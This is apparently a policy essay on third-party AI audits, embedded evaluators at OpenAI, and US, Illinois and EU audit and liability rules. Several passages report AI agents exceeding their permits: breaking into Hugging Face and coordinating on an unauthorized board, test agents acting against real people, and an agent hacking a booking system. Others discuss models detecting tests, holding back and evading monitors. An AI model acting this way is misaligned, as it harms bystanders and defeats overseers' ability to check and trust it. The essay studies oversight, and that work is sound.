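| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with unannounced inspections and records that reveal tampering | Several million dollars a year | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

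They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of that year and level 3 no earlier than 2027.

Auditors would review slow-changing factors, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year. A release, a training run or a serious incident would prompt a separate review, as would changes in the product detected by software that monitors it continuously.

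A higher level means stronger evidence but does not by itself show that a system is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. At level 1, the auditor might report that it found no sign in three weeks of testing that the system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might confirm that the company followed its own release procedure. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion. The company would still decide whether to release the model, though customers, insurers and government buyers could refuse to deal with a company that had no audit.

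Four level 1 audits a year would cost between $1.2 million and $2.4 million. The small nonprofit in the earlier example, whose yearly bill was about $142,000, could not have paid for even one.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini of the Gender Shades audit.

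Embedded evaluators resemble the resident inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator stations at power plants. An embedded evaluator can start work when a training run looks odd or a model misbehaves in internal use, without waiting for a launch. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an early example, which followed a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices over six days to study how the agents had used an unauthorized shared message board to coordinate the attack.

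The letter does not define a pass. Apollo Research proposes that evaluators verify or disprove specific claims by the developer. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), these concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it. A developer should be able to show four things before it continues:

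- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests found no tendency toward it.
- The model never attempted it in internal use.
- Monitors would notice the reasoning behind it.

The developer would still decide what to do if a claim failed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on real decisions.

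The first large trial of the idea began in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking for subversion. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior.

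OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who thought the pilots fell far short of that. The table compares the letter's conditions with the published terms.

| The letter asks for | The OpenAI pilots provide |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends |
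| Several organizations with different expertise | Four organizations, each with its own subject |
| Public findings, with narrow and temporary redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits | Transluce can take disputes to a board committee, but its published terms mention no protection from lawsuits |
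| The access of a highly privileged employee | Selected models and records, conversations mainly with pre-approved staff, and no access to internal Slack messages |

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its board committee will receive Transluce's full report, including the parts the public cannot see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but also called them a retreat from Altman's promise. Both points seem fair. METR will choose its own priorities within an examination of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Outsiders could hardly have done this kind of work a year earlier.

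The interview terms could be a bigger obstacle than the missing Slack messages. Apollo Research cannot publish anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would then know something was missing, but an employee who had seen a serious problem could not get it into the report through an interview alone.

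### Approval on the model of medicines

Gebru's demand that companies prove their products harmless resembles the way the United States approves medicines. Before the first trial in people, a drug company must submit its laboratory evidence to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. After the trials, usually three rounds, the company must apply again for permission to sell the drug. The agency approves the drug for a stated use if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It aims to complete a standard review in ten months.

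An AI version could work the same way. A developer would need permission before using a powerful new model internally, and again before selling it. To pass, the model would have to stay below set limits for particular dangers. A public agency would decide, so this is the only one of these proposals that would let someone other than the developer block a release.

Under voluntary testing, poor evidence need not delay a model's release, even when evaluators have too few hard tasks, as METR did for Mythos 5. A rule like the one for medicines would require the developer to pay for harder tests or wait.

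The comparison is weakest on evidence, because AI safety has few tests as good as a drug trial. A drug trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't, and doctors largely agree on how to count deaths and recoveries. The biology trial with novices was of similar quality, but its results were soon out of date. At OpenAI's pace of about four versions a year, a model approved after a ten-month review would already be three versions out of date.

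### Uses that no test foresaw

People can give a large model new tools or find new uses for it after the evaluators have finished, so their results can become outdated even if the model stays the same. Medicines have a milder form of this problem. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, and some side effects appear only after many people have taken it. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

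Evaluators can partly make up for not knowing how a model will be used by testing its abilities. For example, a model that can find unknown flaws in software could help with attacks nobody has planned yet. This works much less well for harms that depend on the person and the relationship, such as when a chatbot gives a lonely teenager bad advice over several months. Some of these harms will show up only in use, so testing before release can't replace incident reports and research on the finished product.

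### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave well because it can detect that someone is testing it. Apollo Research argues that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in an evaluation and act differently afterwards.

The possibility that a model recognizes a test weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. Opus 5 completed the simulated network attack, so it had the ability to do so whether or not it recognized the test. When a model fails a task or declines to deceive anyone, the evaluator must consider that it may be holding back.

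Apollo's answer is white-box access, which could let evaluators look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. Embedded evaluators can also read records of ordinary internal work, where the model has less reason to think anyone is testing it. But those records are only as good as the monitoring. If each attempt at subversion has the same, independent chance of detection, then:

Chance of finding nothing = (1 − chance of detecting each attempt)^number of attempts

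If monitors catch half of all attempts and the model makes five, the evaluator has about a 3% chance of finding nothing. If they catch one in ten, the chance is 59%. These estimates are too optimistic if the model has learned to avoid the monitors, because when one attempt goes unnoticed, the others will tend to as well. A clean record therefore means little until someone has measured how well the monitors work. METR has preliminarily agreed to do another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

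### Risks before release and changes after it

Developers use their models internally for weeks or months before selling them. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased research system, so a test shortly before its release would have come after the break-in. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge during development.

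This is a strong objection to making release the only trigger for testing, but testing before release is still useful because criminals and careless customers generally cannot misuse a model until they have access to it. The remedy is to add an earlier check, as drug law does before the first human trial, or to have evaluators present throughout.

Models can also change after launch. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o about a year after the model first went on sale, so no test of the original could have caught it. Brundage and colleagues note that much smaller changes can matter too, such as a new tool or a looser filter. They want audit reports to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change. At level 2, auditors would also check that the model they tested is the one customers are using.

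Requiring approval for every change could itself cause harm. If OpenAI had needed a three-week review before restoring the older GPT-4o, users would have been left with the faulty version during that time. US regulators avoid this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers get approval in advance for a described set of changes, which they can then make without applying again. An AI regulator could do the same, and always allow a return to an approved version.

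### Scarce evaluators and the price of delay

Brundage and colleagues count a few hundred full-time independent evaluators, too few to cover many subjects at many developers. Apollo's team of six will spend the equivalent of two full working years on subversion at one company. Keeping a team of that size at each of five developers all year would take 30 people for a single subject. Ten subjects would take 300 people, which could be the whole field.

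The shortage also leaves the system fragile. During a hacking evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, AI agents with internet access went outside their task and acted against real people. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident, which it reported in August, and resumed most of its work around the end of September. Few other organizations could have taken over. The people the agents targeted also bore the effects of testing they had never agreed to.

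Better tools and more training would eventually help. Until then, evaluators could focus on the most capable models and check minor updates briefly.

Delaying releases for outside tests also has drawbacks. If a developer released four models a year and waited three weeks for a test each time, the delays would total 12 weeks. Patients and businesses would wait longer for useful products, and a developer that skipped the tests could overtake one that waited. The delay is shorter if evaluators work alongside the company's own testers instead of starting after they finish. Embedded evaluators could do this most easily, because they would already know the systems. A rule that applied to every developer would also remove much of the advantage of skipping the tests.

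### When a weak test reassures people

A company can advertise that independent experts examined its model, and few customers will ask how long the experts had. A level 1 auditor accepts much of what the company says without verifying it, so a clean report can make people more confident than the evidence justifies.

The evaluators may also have reasons to be lenient. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard for failing to address pending job offers or an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Transluce takes no fee, but it hopes for broader access to OpenAI in early 2027, and OpenAI can decide whether to grant it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the forum members' ties to the AI industry and to the same group of donors, though these ties don't prove that any finding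 was wrong.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state in each report its level and the questions they could not answer. Transluce and Apollo will publish the limits on their work, and Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI refused. These disclosures help experts and journalists more than ordinary customers. A weak test is still better than none if it finds faults that the developer then fixes, but it shouldn't count as permission to release a model.

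### One model or the whole company

An audit can reach the right conclusion about one product and still mislead people about the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A developer may have a safe flagship model and a riskier one that only its staff or a few customers use. Its public service may be well protected, but thieves could still steal the model's weights from a poorly guarded server and run the model without safeguards. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one chat may still help if someone splits the request between two chats.

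Continuous review of the company could catch these problems, along with rushed decisions and warnings that managers ignored. It suits risks from internal use, theft and subversion. But it requires far more access and trust, and evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may come to share its views. It can also miss harms to customers that never appear in the company's records, which a parents' group with an ordinary account might notice first.

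A test tied to a release is narrower than a standing review of the company, but other teams can repeat it if the developer keeps a copy of the model. Its results also arrive when a regulator or a large customer could most easily refuse the product. The two work best together, with a separate test whenever a model reaches a new group of users, starting with the developer's own staff.

American developers have now promised something closer to the company-wide version. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a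 board committee to read the auditors' reports. In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies would hire the auditors by the end of the year and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which leaves each board to decide what to do if the auditor finds that the controls don't work.

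## What laws and bills on outside audits require

Under the White House accord, each company's board decides what to do about a bad audit. A statute can take that decision away from the board and specify who must be audited, what the auditor checks and how much the public sees. Legislators have been cautious about using that power. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, but the requirement does not take effect until 2028.

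### The main rules compared

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety plan, describe each new model and report serious incidents. Illinois copied most of this in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and added a yearly audit. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would create two kinds of outside check and override much of what the states have done. The EU AI Act applies to developers that offer models in Europe, and they can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that has detailed rules on outside evaluators.

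The American rules apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They center on a "frontier AI framework", the developer's own written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks.

| | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | California's in force since January 2026, New York's starts January 2027 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | House bill, in committee in September 2026 | Same bill | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
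| Who is covered | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Generally, models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations |
| What outsiders must check | Nothing | Whether the company follows its plan and the disclosure rules | Whether the company follows its plan | Whether the plan and safeguards are good enough | The model's most serious risks, if the developer signed the code |
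| When | No audit | Every year | Every year | At least every six months | Before release, with exceptions |
| Who checks | No one | A qualified firm the developer hires | A qualified firm the developer hires | A licensed IVO the developer hires | Qualified evaluators the developer finds |
| Who pays | No audit | Developer | Developer | Developer, under rules still to be written | Left to the developer and evaluator |
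| What the public sees | The plan and a report on each model | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report | Summaries, where they help reduce risk |
| What can follow a bad result | Fines for breaking the plan | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Corrective action, or an emergency order if the danger is imminent | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |

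### How the states settled on plans and reports

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favored outside assessment of developers' safety claims and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, much like the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the resulting approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies have the power to verify that evidence.

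SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires far more disclosure than verification. One draft included yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. The law also gives outside researchers no safe harbor. A developer has to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the law sets no minimum, so a company that hardly used them could apparently comply by saying so. Ziosi concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group and contributed to that analysis, has since joined Anthropic, and developers often want to hire the people who know enough to advise a government on this subject.

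The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and made the law similar to California's.

Illinois legislators restored the audit requirement, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's client note, identifies as the notable difference from the California and New York laws. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an outside firm every year to check whether it has complied with the act's section on plans and disclosures. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

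The act lists ten subjects that a company's plan must cover, from risk thresholds to cybersecurity, but the company decides what to write about each. It has a reason to promise little, because the state can fine it for breaking its own plan. If a company promised to test whether each model can help with biological weapons and to have two executives approve the result, the auditor would look for the test records and the signatures. The company could still have followed its plan if the test was so easy that any model would pass.

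The Illinois act requires a developer to show its auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions, but the developer can stop them from copying files or taking notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. The act also entitles the attorney general and the state emergency agency to the redacted report, so the officials who enforce the law may know little more about the audit than the public does.

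Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine is $3 million per violation, about what OpenAI spent on research and development every two hours in early 2025. A developer may worry more about bad publicity from the published report than about the fine.

A separate part of the act takes effect earlier, in January 2027. It requires large developers to register with the state and share the cost of administering the law through a levy, which pays for the officials but not for the auditors.

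### Licensing the auditors

Under the Illinois act, the developer judges whether an auditor is competent. Several other proposals would have government decide who can audit. California's AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enroll with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. The bill would help the public spot bad auditors, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

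SB 813, another California proposal from 2025, went further. Its original version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers legal protection. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations, backed the bill. Virginia legislators considered a similar idea in HB 797. Fathom argues that a legislature can't rewrite technical rules every few months, but expert bodies under public supervision could keep their methods current. This approach resembles the "regulatory market" that Hadfield and Clark proposed, and developers could still seek out the most lenient verifier.

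### The FRONTIER Act's three sizes of developer

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed audit rules of the American proposals. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. The bill had five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

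A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model above the computing threshold. It must then publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue, must also publish a plan, register and have a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, also needs an IVO.

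The spending test would cover a heavily funded company with few customers, which could be exempt from the Illinois audit because that law counts only revenue. But a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would be outside both upper tiers, since a company has to meet both conditions. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods allow companies to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

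A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules. These would include minimum requirements for developers' plans, so a company could not pass the yearly audit with an empty plan. The audit would otherwise closely follow the Illinois version.

### What an IVO would do

An IVO would judge whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough, which neither the Illinois audit nor the yearly federal one would do. It would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would cover models the company uses only internally. To get a license, it would have to show the Under Secretary that its methods are adequate and that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves the details on conflicts of interest and funding to later rules. An IVO could struggle to prove its independence because it would have so few possible clients.

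The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over a draft that officials had never seen. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether those fixes were adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have a week to report it. Government officials could also challenge the company's redactions in the public version.

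An IVO could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem. This resembles Bova's recommendation to withhold payment from auditors who miss unsafe behavior. Both penalties depend on someone discovering what the auditor missed.

The definition of "good enough" is more lenient than it first appears. Under the FRONTIER Act, risk reduction is acceptable when:

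anticipated benefits of the model > its remaining catastrophic risk

Estimates of harms and benefits both have to reflect how likely the outcomes are and how large. Suppose an IVO estimated a one in 10,000 chance each year that a model would help someone kill 100,000 people, which is an expected 10 deaths a year. If the IVO also expected the model to save 1,000 lives a year through better medicine, the model could meet the standard. Regulators of medicines and dams make similar judgments, but they usually have far better data. No one can estimate the chance of a new kind of AI disaster to within a factor of ten, and a developer will always be able to describe large benefits.

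The formula also adds up gains and losses across different people. A model could therefore pass an assessment that follows the rules exactly and still impose an externality, with customers and shareholders receiving most of the benefit while strangers bear the risk.

### The 72-hour referral and emergency orders

If an IVO decides that a model's lack of adequate safeguards poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

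The Secretary could issue a provisional order the same day, before finishing a full investigation, and could skip the usual warning if there was no time for one. That order would expire by July 19, after 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing by June 14, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

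An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, in general, later models trained largely on its output, so a company could not avoid it by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Secretary, a political appointee, would decide whether to use these serious powers. The bill neither requires the Secretary to act on a referral nor sets a deadline for doing so. It would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could challenge less formal pressure in court.

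### Override of state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting tied to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

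The wording leaves unclear whether the override would cancel SB 53. A company would argue that it does, as the summary implies, while California could reply that obligations in force since January 2026 are not "new". The timing could also create a gap, because the override has no delayed start, but large developers would not have to publish a federal safety plan or undergo an audit until a year after the bill became law. During that year, a developer might be free of California's requirements without yet having to publish a federal plan, although the requirement to file federal reports on new models would apply at once.

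The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on fewer subjects than an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, but its override has no end date and would last unless Congress changed it. Obernolte and Trahan released the earlier draft in June 2026. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years while requiring audits twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as drawn from that draft.

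To avoid duplicate requirements, Illinois's SB 315 lets the state recognize a federal law with equivalent or stricter audit rules. A developer that complies with the federal law then counts as complying with the state law. If Congress later weakened the federal rules, Illinois could withdraw the recognition and enforce its own rules.

The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September, with new language on containing models after the break-in at Hugging Face. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee early that month. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor. If Congress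 has not passed the bill by January 3, 2027, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether a release has to wait for an outside test

Neither the three state laws nor the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to get an outside test before releasing a model. A company could publish its report on launch day, and the report would only have to disclose how far outsiders had taken part in the assessment. At OpenAI's pace of about four versions a year, two could come out between IVO reports. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a major change, but the company would not have to wait for the result.

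The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring outside audits. A developer that signs it agrees to complete a risk assessment before putting a powerful model on the European market, and independent evaluators normally have to take part. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar in safety to one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without one if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of extra uncertainty. Evaluators are scarce, so companies may often be able to say they found nobody qualified.

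Even when outside evaluators take part, the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A signatory needs an outside test to release a model, but the model does not have to pass it.

The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The act binds all of them and requires them to evaluate their models, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. After release, signatories of the code must give some independent evaluators free access to the model and promise not to retaliate against them for their research. This provides part of the safe harbor that California left out.

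European regulators have stronger powers than the code alone suggests. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or take it off the market. Like the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, this power only helps once someone has noticed the danger. None of these rules adopts the approval system used for medicines.

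### Harms that fall outside the definition

The complaint about unequal effort began with racist labels and sexual images in training data, harms that the American audit rules barely address. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act define a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with certain weapons, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

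Grok's roughly 3 million sexualized images would not qualify, because humiliation is not property damage and the images did not come from one incident. A chatbot that gave slightly worse medical advice to thousands of patients with foreign-sounding names would not qualify either, even if more than 50 of them became seriously ill, because the harm would be spread over thousands of separate conversations. An auditor could find that a developer had fully followed its plan without checking for either problem.

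Some real security incidents could also go unreported under Illinois law. OpenAI lost control of the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers. Under the FRONTIER Act, losing control of a frontier model is a reportable incident even if no one is hurt. In Illinois, it is reportable only if someone is hurt or killed, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that greatly raised the risk of catastrophe. Illinois also requires a report about stolen model weights only if the theft leads to injury or death, and by then a warning would be of limited use.

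A broader Illinois bill, HB 4705 (the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*), combined audits of large frontier developers with child protection plans and also covered large chatbot providers. Illinois enacted SB 315, which does not include the child protection plans.

In Europe, the code's list of serious risks includes harmful manipulation alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control, and the act's definition of systemic risk also covers risks to fundamental rights. Separate rules require the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, to examine their data for bias, though companies can usually check their own compliance. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

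New York City has required outside audits for bias since 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor examine it every year and must publish a summary. The main measure is:

Impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If the software picks 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the software. But the published ratio could help someone sue for discrimination.

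*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Some of the other employers may not have used such software, or may have decided that the law did not apply to them, but an outsider could not tell which. The law also puts the duty on the employer. A developer whose model is inside the software doesn't have to pay for the audit or answer for the ratio, so the cost of testing can again fall on someone other than the company that built the model.

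The FRONTIER Act would probably leave states free to require bias audits, because its override covers only subjects linked to catastrophic risk. This is less certain because one passage protects state rules for businesses that use AI only if those rules put no obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release". A developer challenging a state bias law would surely cite that condition.

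There is a reasonable case for starting with catastrophes, because they could kill people who had no chance to protect themselves, and courts are badly suited to compensating victims of a disaster that could bankrupt the developer. Existing discrimination and consumer protection laws already cover many smaller harms. But victims can use those laws only if someone finds the harm, and under the new audit rules that work still falls to academics, charities and journalists.

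### The arguments over a national rule

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act mainly argue that companies need one set of rules. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", and his cosponsor Scott Franklin stressed that it would apply to only a handful of companies. OpenAI had asked for something similar a year earlier, in an August 2025 letter to Newsom. It urged California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the US government. This would have spared developers duplicate work and let them satisfy a state law with voluntary promises.

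Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the frontier safety laws in Illinois, California and New York as substantially harmonized and as a de facto national standard. A developer that met the Illinois requirements would already have done most of what the other two states require. The fear of 50 conflicting state laws is therefore not yet well founded for frontier safety. The argument for federal rules would be stronger if other states adopted different definitions or required separate audits.

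State politicians have resisted federal override for some time. In June 2025, 260 state legislators from all 50 states wrote to Congress opposing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation because many of them "are captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to the June draft of the federal bill. Their criticism may not apply to the FRONTIER Act, which leaves states much more room, but it shows how little trust there is that Washington would enforce a national standard.

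The cost of audits is a weak objection to requiring them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 315 covers. Universities, small start-ups and nonprofits such as LAION fall well below the thresholds. Staff time and delays would add to the cost, but companies that can afford to train frontier models can afford this too.

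Worries about capture are harder to answer. The Commerce Department, which would license the IVOs, also has the job of promoting American business. It would have to certify each IVO's methods as adequate before anyone has agreed on what adequate methods are. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know. Strict standards might leave very large developers with no licensed IVO to hire. The bill allows for this by starting the duty only a year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its license. The department might instead set standards so low that companies could advertise a government-approved assessment that proved very little. Congress's own auditors would report each year on whether the IVOs were independent and numerous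 enough, so legislators would at least learn if the system was failing.

Britain is seeking an agreement among governments first. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Under the compact, which is still only a proposal, participating countries would agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

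## Who pays when a model does harm

The new American audit laws deal with catastrophes, so people whom a model harms in smaller ways usually have to sue. A lawsuit comes after the harm, but the prospect of one can persuade a company to test its next model more carefully. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) suggests that making companies pay may be one of the strongest incentives to prevent harm.

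A developer that cares only about money will run a test when:

cost of testing < s × (fall in the probability of harm) × (size of the harm)

Let s be the share of the harm that the developer would have to pay for. Suppose a test costs $0.5 million, including the repairs it leads to, and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 2% to 1%. The test prevents $1 million of harm on average, so society gains $0.5 million. The developer saves only s × $1 million, so it runs the test only if s is above one half. If it expects to pay for 40% of any harm, it would spend $0.5 million to save $0.4 million, so it will skip the test.

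Bad publicity also costs a company money, and many people at AI companies want to avoid hurting anyone whether or not they would have to pay. But a company rushing to release a model will find it easier to drop a test that costs more than it saves.

### Why developers seldom expect to pay in full

A victim usually has to prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer was at fault. If a patient dies after following a chatbot's advice, the family may have to rule out the illness and the doctor as causes. As in the discrimination cases that Cen and colleagues studied, claimants generally have less money, expertise and information than the companies they sue. Developers protect their models and data as trade secrets, which makes evidence hard to get, especially when the claimant is suing an employer and the developer is not part of the case.

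Cause can be hard to prove. In the example, the test would have prevented only half of the accidents. A victim in a US civil case generally has to show that the missing test would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and a 50% chance is just below that standard. Evidence about the particular fault could be enough to meet it, but the company holds most of that evidence.

Many losses are too small to sue over. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. No lawyer would take the bumped person's case, though a million such losses of $20 each would total $20 million. Victims can sometimes sue as a group, and some laws set a minimum payment for each violation. US copyright law does this, so authors suing Anthropic over pirated books did not have to prove what each copy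 had cost them. That helps explain why the company agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion.

Customers may also have given up some of their rights. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the past year, and required most US disputes to go to private arbitration. Courts do not always enforce such terms, especially after a death or serious injury.

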